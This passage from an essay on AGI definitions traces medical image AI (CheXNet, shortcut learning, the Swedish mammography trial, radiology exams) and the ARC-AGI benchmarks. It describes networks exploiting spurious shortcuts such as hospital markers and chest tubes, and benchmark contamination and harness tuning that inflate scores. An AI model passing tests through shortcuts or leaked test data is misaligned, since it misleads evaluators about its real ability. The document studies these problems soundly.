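The disagreement continued after Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that when Fable 5.2 came out in November, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is brilliant at some things and poor at others that seem no harder. Such a system can qualify as AGI under a definition that averages over tasks, but not under one that requires a minimum level in every ability.

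Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying several types of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025. DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and the result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A single person chose and scored the definitions, so the test needs repeating with independent scorers, as well as with newer systems.

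Technical comparisons usually omit the question of who writes the definition and who profits from it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in announcing a historic model, and under its reported agreement with Microsoft, the timing of such an announcement could affect both companies' rights. This doesn't make Brockman wrong, but it is a good reason to prefer a definition that someone else wrote down before the model appeared.

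### The definitions applied to two systems

The right-hand column below refers to the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Where there is no published result, the entry is a judgement based on the definition's wording.

| Definition | CheXNet | Current frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across all computable environments, in *Universal Intelligence* | Very low, like Deep Blue | No exact score is possible; almost certainly far above CheXNet |
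| Most cognitive tasks, at the level of the median skilled adult | Narrow, though possibly "Competent" or better at its one task | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is plausible but depends on the list of tasks |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult, in *A Definition of AGI* | About 0%, since spotting pneumonia isn't among the tests | No known score since GPT-5's 57%; falls short if notes don't count as memory |
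| Half thought, half sensory and motor ability, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | Close to 0 | At most about 0.5 without a body or sensory ability |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No | Not yet: 41.3% of remote freelance projects, with physical work left out |
| Generally smarter than humans | No | Yes, according to Brockman; no agreed test |
| An artificial scientist | No | In part: solves open problems and does some research tasks, but people usually choose the questions |

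## What medical image diagnosis shows

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls that Hinton said it would take ten years at most. Gans, an economist who was there, remembers that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and that neither objected.

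Finding disease in scans is a good test of whether success at a narrow task leads towards generality. Researchers have worked on it for a decade, with large public image collections and human experts to compare their systems with.

### CheXNet against four radiologists

A year later CheXNet seemed to prove Hinton right. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled the same 420 X-rays as the network. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared them on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of ill patients found):

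F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of them scored 0.442. The confidence interval for CheXNet's advantage over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the true advantage may have been tiny.

All of these scores are low. A reader who found half the pneumonias and was right in a third of positive calls would get 0.40. The scores are low partly because the study had no independent record of who had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each of the five readers, four radiologists and the network, with the other four, so a reader scored well by agreeing with the others. The radiologists evidently disagreed a great deal. They also had only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. CheXNet matched them at a task that was harder and more artificial than their ordinary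 work.

### Ten years later

The outer limit of Hinton's prediction passed in November 2026. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of nearly 2,300 people. Staff who operate the scanners are also scarce, and the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 short, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

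A lack of products doesn't explain this. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said his forecast had been that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years, but this narrower version also failed.

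Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two need different evidence. The employment figures show that the advice was bad. They are much weaker evidence of what the machines can do, because a hospital might keep hiring for legal reasons or because it has more scans to read. The machines' performance on new patients is a better test of the technology.

### Shortcuts

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network with the CheXNet design on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. They tested it on new X-rays from those two systems and on X-rays from a third, Indiana University. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on the new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and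 0.815 on those from Indiana.

About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, one of the training hospitals, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. As a result, roughly nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about two in ten of those without it did. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, since Zech and colleagues found that one trained to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

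To test whether this was the cause, they resampled the X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. When they instead made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's accuracy rose at home and fell in Indiana.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network lowers its loss by using a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but is unrelated to the disease. Tests on data from the same source will not reveal the shortcut, because it works there too. It becomes apparent under distribution shift, when the data the network is used on differ from its training data.

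COVID-19 was a more extreme case. In the first year of the pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the virus on chest X-rays almost perfectly, but they had usually taken the COVID images from one collection and the healthy ones from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such systems in 2021. The AUC was above 0.99 on images from the training sources but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. To find out what the networks were using, they made heat maps and trained a second kind of network to alter an X-ray until it resembled the other class. This second kind of network changed the lettering, the edges of the picture and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as the lungs.

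A shortcut can even be a sign of medical treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by putting a tube in the chest, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. Rajpurkar and colleagues include a patient with both a pneumothorax and a chest tube among the successes they illustrate. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later evaluated patients with and without a tube separately. They found that a network of this type had an AUC of 0.94 when the tube was there and 0.77 when it wasn't, so it did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

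Vision-language models can have the same problems as small classifiers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems with publicly available weights 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" regardless of the image. Four systems did use the image, but they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. A language model given no images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received them.

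The researchers also replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. The only pure image classifier in the study still diagnosed the disease in question 84% of the time. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, mostly refused to answer, usually replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It did this without anyone listing cats as an exception, whereas Wollek and colleagues had to list hands and knees for CheXNet. Breadth helped Gemma detect when the question made no sense, but it didn't make the model good at diagnosing real X-rays, on which the classifier was more accurate.

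### When disease is rare

Even a network with no shortcuts can become much less useful when it moves to another hospital. A test has a sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A doctor who has just read a positive result wants to know something else, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the chance that the patient is really ill. It follows from Bayes' rule:

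PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the sensitivity and the specificity are both 90%, and 1,000 people take the test.

| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 34%, as in the Mount Sinai X-rays | 306 | 66 | 82% |
| 1%, as in the NIH X-rays | 9 | 99 | 8% |

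In the last row, eleven out of every twelve alarms are false, although the test is as good as in the first row. Developers often measure accuracy on collections in which about half the patients are ill, because studies of rare diseases are slow and expensive. A tool can get excellent results on such a collection and still overwhelm a screening clinic with false alarms.

### The mammography trial

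Breast screening is an extreme example of testing for a rare disease, since fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer at any given visit. Medical AI's best evidence also comes from breast screening, in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also helped the radiologists make their decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, the same type of model as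 CheXNet.

The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, concern interval cancers, which are detected between two screening visits after nothing was found at the first.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
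| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain this, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed only to show that the number would not rise by much.

The gain in sensitivity does not by itself show that patients benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. This figure would have risen even if all the extra cancers had been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Settling the question would take many years of counting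 advanced cancers and deaths.

False alarms did not become a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, doctors recalled 2.2% of the AI group for more tests and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000 women in that group, so about 28% of those recalled had the disease. At a specificity of 90%, doctors would have recalled about 100 healthy women in every 1,000. Two non-randomised studies found similar gains from AI, with detection up by 17% and 18%.

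MASAI is a very good result for applied machine learning, but it didn't depend on generality. Transpara can't read a chest X-ray, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested people working with a program. Such programs may also be about as accurate as they can get on their own, according to researchers who compared two versions of Transpara on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. Its AUC was 0.928, and three other systems tested on Norwegian data had reached between 0.921 and 0.928.

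### The classification task and the job

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small round spot in the right lung. If the same spot was there five years ago, it is probably a harmless scar. If it wasn't there last spring, the patient needs more tests soon. CheXNet would give the same probability in both cases, because its only input is the current image.

A radiologist compares the scan with older ones, reads the patient's history, works out which diagnoses would explain both and answers the referring doctor's question. Mall and colleagues, who work for Harrison.ai, write that the company's current products detect a fixed list of findings very accurately but help with only one part of this work. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient should have, perform biopsies, discuss cases with surgeons and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton drew his conclusion about the whole job from a single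 task.

Rising demand can use up the time saved by doing one task faster. In 2024, demand for imaging in Britain grew by 8%, while the number of radiologists grew by 4.7%. If looking at images took 40% of a radiologist's day and software halved that time, each radiologist could handle 25% more scans. Demand growing at 8% a year would absorb that gain in three years.

Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that handing over a task also requires someone who can tell when the machine is wrong. People may lose that skill by relying on the machine. In a Polish study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they became used to AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

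Language models are supposed to supply most of what CheXNet lacked. They can take several images along with the patient's history, draft a report and answer questions about it. If breadth is what was missing, they should do well at the whole job, provided they can detect what is in the scan.

### General models on difficult scans

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), compares five AI models with four radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult cases. Two radiologists chose the cases, each with one image and one unambiguous diagnosis. The images were X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and a reverse image search found no copies of them online. The people and models had to name the single most specific diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

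| Reader | Date of test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs | November 2025 | 57% |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports the November result. One case was an inflamed appendix. GPT-5 had not found the appendix, and it alternated between two other bowel conditions before choosing one. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described the swelling around it, ruled out five conditions that look similar and gave the right diagnosis.

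The second version of the test, which appeared in 2026, used 200 cases to test 16 models and also scores confidence. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" earns none. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly level with the radiologists.

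The gap between those two results comes from declining to answer when unsure. A reader who is right in 60% of cases and always fully confident scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. A reader who is right in the same 60% but says "I don't know" in the rest scores 1,200. Several models would have scored much higher by answering fewer cases. The systems trained specially for medicine were among the worst at holding back, since they attempted nearly every case.

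General models roughly doubled their score on the first test in three months, whereas the mammography programs seem to have levelled off. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the general models started from a low base and some of the cancers that mammography programs miss may not be visible on the image. RadLE also gives its readers one well-chosen picture per case, but a real CT scan has hundreds of slices, and the hard part may be noticing the one that matters. Newer versions have since replaced the models that led the 2026 results.

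### Specialised systems built on general ones

Specialist models still outperform general ones on some tests. Mall and colleagues built Harrison.Rad 1.5 from a language model and an image network, using about 6.5 million imaging studies. They tested it on a mock version of the short-case exam that British radiologists sit, with 16 papers of 25 X-rays each. The full system passed 10 of the papers, and none of the general models passed any.

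The test conditions favoured the company's own model, however. The company wrote and ran the mock examination, and an AI judge marked the answers. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, barely enough for a short paragraph. On multiple-choice questions, where answer length matters less, the specialist model had a small lead over GPT-5.4 in diagnosis, at 82.0% to 77.6%, and GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling left from right. In a more informative, independent contest in 2025, judges found 65.4% of the reports drafted by the previous version of Harrison.Rad clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

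The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 77 models for *Sage-Med* (2026) and found that existing medical models trailed general ones on 29 of 31 public tests with images. The laboratory's own medical model did better. It was built by training Intern-S2-Preview, a general scientific model, on tens of millions of medical records, which raised the average score on those 31 tests from 52.2% to 58.3%. On private data from 14 hospitals and institutions, the new model averaged 57.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol at 51.2%.

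So specialised training still helps, but as a last stage on top of a general model. This is the reverse of the first-step fallacy, in which people expect narrow systems to grow into general ones.

Both medical and general models are still weakest at perception. The Shanghai laboratory found that making models larger mainly improved their handling of text, and that letting them reason for longer didn't close the gap in vision. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on chest X-rays. The models did adequately at detecting that something was there, but much worse at judging or correcting its outline. The medical models had almost no advantage over the general ones.

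This gap should trouble supporters of scaling. If all abilities rose together as models grew, a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to trace the edge of a shadow on a lung. A likely explanation is the training data, which contain an enormous amount of text about medicine but comparatively few scans with precise descriptions. If so, the gap comes from missing data rather than a missing component. The six-point gain in *Sage-Med* fits this explanation, but it is modest for so much extra data.

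### What passed between diagnosis and general models

CheXNet started with weights trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. This method, called transfer learning, relies on edges and textures being useful in any picture. Its benefit for medicine turned out to be smaller than people assumed. In 2019, Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that small networks trained from scratch did about as well on large medical image collections as standard networks that started from ImageNet weights.

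The design of the network came from photograph recognition too, and a version of the same idea now runs through language models. In a very deep network, the signal that tells the early layers how to change can fade on its way back. If each of 100 layers multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.003% remains. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, who were working on image recognition, had each layer add its result to its input instead of replacing it:

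output = x + f(x)

The signal can then travel back along the "x" path without shrinking. CheXNet's design connects its layers even more densely. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has He's shortcut connection around every part of every layer. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, so general models do rely heavily on methods developed for narrow applications, though mostly for translation and photographs rather than X-rays.

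Medical imaging did give something back. In 2020 a group at Stanford that included Curtis Langlotz, one of CheXNet's makers, wanted to train on X-rays without paying doctors to label them. Hospitals already store a written report with each image, so the group trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, to work out which report belonged to which X-ray. For an image i in a batch, the loss is

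L = −log [ exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) / τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between the network's representations of image i and report j, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. For example, if τ is 1 and an image has a similarity of 2 to the right report and 0 to each of three others, the network gives the right report a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false ones.

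The method was called ConVIRT. In 2021 OpenAI applied a simplified version to 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, named it CLIP, and credited ConVIRT. CLIP could recognise kinds of objects without having been given labelled examples of them. Mall and colleagues describe how researchers then connected image networks of this type to language models, producing chatbots that can discuss a photograph. The idea also returned to medicine in 2022, when a system called CheXzero learned from reports alone to detect diseases on chest X-rays about as well as experts.

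The U-Net also came from biomedical imaging. Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues designed it in 2015 to outline cells in microscope pictures. The first half of the network shrinks an image to capture the overall layout, and the second half enlarges it, using fine detail copied from the first. Several years later, the U-Net became the core of the first widely used AI image generators.

These routes did not transfer any diagnostic skill. Nobody built a general model out of CheXNet's weights, and what it learned about pneumonia doesn't help with writing a contract. The useful ideas also didn't depend on how well the networks diagnosed disease. ConVIRT mattered because hospitals happen to keep images and text together, and it would have mattered just as much with mediocre accuracy on X-rays.

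CheXNet was therefore a by-product of general image recognition. Research on medical image diagnosis was largely separate from general machine learning research, but it contributed at least two good ideas to that research and now builds many of its own systems from general models. Jordan and Mitchell were right that rising scores on X-rays were poor evidence of progress towards AGI. From 2017 on, those scores gave almost no indication of when a machine would be able to discuss a scan, since that depended on work with text. But the history doesn't support the stronger claim that applied machine learning is a separate enterprise. The transformer came out of a translation project, and nobody in 2017 could have told from the accuracy figures that work on translation would matter so much more than work on detecting pneumonia.

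## How well current systems learn unfamiliar tasks

A trainee radiologist can learn to recognise a new disease from a description and a few scans. CheXNet, a model that detects disease in chest X-rays, needed retraining to do so. Language models can do some new tasks without retraining, but their successes are hard to interpret. When a model answers an unusual question, it may have worked out the answer, or its training text may have included something similar. To tell which, researchers need tasks on which memorised answers are little help.

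### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, who devised the best-known tasks of this kind, explained the reasoning behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program with a complete table of the right moves would play perfectly without having learned anything. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors and its experience. By "priors" he means all the knowledge a system starts with, not only probabilities. In a simplified form,

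intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Here, a task's difficulty means the part of its solution that the system could not have learned in training. If the training data included the exact task, the difficulty is zero, and solving the task shows no intelligence.

Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 30 units of experience and the other needs 980. The denominator adds knowledge and experience, giving 50 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the first is 20 times as intelligent on this task. The full definition measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program that could do the task, and nobody can calculate that length in general. Legg and Hutter's measure can't be calculated in general for the same reason.

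*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. A doctor with 30 years of experience is valuable mainly for what she already knows. Still, every competent adult can handle some unfamiliar tasks, and a machine that could do only what it had practised would lack that ability.

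### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, each first grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the black cells inside the loops are yellow and everything else is the same. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct.

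Most people solve the puzzle within seconds. They need to understand inside and outside, as small children do, but they don't need language or schooling. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only this kind of "core knowledge", which also includes objects, counting and basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones doesn't solve a new one.

For years, language models could hardly solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although pretraining had grown enormously in between. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. It was one of the first models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its scores are some of the best evidence that such training added an ability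 that a lower pretraining loss had not produced by itself. However, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that, according to OpenAI, the tested version had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with about 30 seconds for the earlier set. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The startup Poetiq got 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

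### How practice can replace learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run contests based on the puzzles, suspects that practice explains part of this progress. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could do it without ever seeing the secret test puzzles:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
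3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the cycle with millions more puzzles.

A secret puzzle is then likely to resemble something the model has practised, and the model has much less to work out.

The foundation found reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that shows the model had seen ARC data. ARC files store colours as numbers. The foundation's prompt contained the numbers but mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. This doesn't show that the model was deliberately trained on ARC puzzles, since they are all over the internet. The foundation says it doesn't know how much the exposure helped.

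### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation released a new test that replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. In later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

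Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less with them. The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For one level,

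score = (h / a)²

Here a is the system's number of actions and h is the median for the people who completed the level. If the median is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system gets a small bonus for using fewer actions than the human median, which can make up for slower levels but not for unfinished ones.

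This formula penalizes extra actions heavily. A system that finishes all five levels using twice as many actions as people scores 25% for the game. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. Readers therefore can't tell from a middling score how many games a system can complete.

A perfect score is much better than an average person's performance. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

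### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table gives scores on 55 of the private games. The two columns of scores differ in the harness.

| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | no result |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% | no result |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 0.18% | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | no result |
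| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no result |

A system would get the same result as GPT-5.5 if it matched people on the first level of three or four games and achieved nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports three common kinds of failure, based on a review of 160 recordings.

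The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the 1970s arcade game. This is very close to the failure Chollet's definition is meant to expose, since the model used a stored skill where it needed a new one.

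Finally, a model could win a level using the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving, but Opus kept clicking in the second level, which required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them.

### What the harness leaves out

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI examined the recordings and found two features of the foundation's harness that made learning difficult.

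Models of this kind write out private reasoning before each move. The standard harness deleted that reasoning after every action and kept only the short reply, so Sol had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 grids, which is too few to cover some levels.

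OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it became too long, a step known as compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same, and the new settings contained no hints about the games.

The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Under the standard harness, which lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. With OpenAI's settings, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, its best score was 99.9%. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it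 had been wrong.

The amount of reasoning mattered much less when the adapter let Astra keep it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning off and at most 99.9% with it on. Under the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and much of the extra reasoning probably went into recovering what it had already worked out. Yet Astra did better there with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because, with private reasoning off, it puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

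### The rules Astra wrote for itself

Astra's notes under the standard harness show part of how it learned. It wrote down where objects were, what they did and what it planned to do, in a shorthand it made up during the game. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. A plan in another game reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts.

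The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Gary Marcus took the notes as support for his view that intelligence needs symbols. The notes also directly address the most common failure from the spring, because a model that has written a rule in general form can use it in the next level.

In a more elaborate harness that let it run programs, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, and the foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

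### Which score counts

After Astra's release, its score of 99.9% was widely shared, usually next to Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that this comparison mixes the two harnesses. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Under the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, the nearest comparison is 38.3% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra, which understates the gain because Sol played the easier public games. Both comparisons show a very large improvement in less than two months.

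The foundation prefers the standard harness because it is the same for every company's model, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The foundation also has good reason to distrust custom harnesses. A team at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the score was 0% with or without it, so the harness's designers had evidently supplied part of the intelligence behind the higher score.

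In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) got even better results from existing models. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. The foundation never uses public games in its official scores, because anyone can study them. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

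Unlike these harnesses, OpenAI's settings contain nothing about games. They let the model remember what it was thinking, which every human tester could do, so 99.9% seems the fairer measure of whether a system can learn such games. The standard harness is better for comparing how well models choose what to write down, and by that measure Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is right, the dispute makes little difference to the comparison with ordinary people, because even 62.7% is well above that.

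The score counts actions but not computation, so a system can consider a thousand possible moves before making one without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts experience and not computation, but a definition that counted every resource would put Astra further behind. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

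### The contest results of December 2026

The foundation also holds a yearly contest in which entries must run offline on limited hardware, so contestants can't use the largest models. In 2025 the winning team scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. In the 2026 results, released on December 4, Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% target, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The team Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

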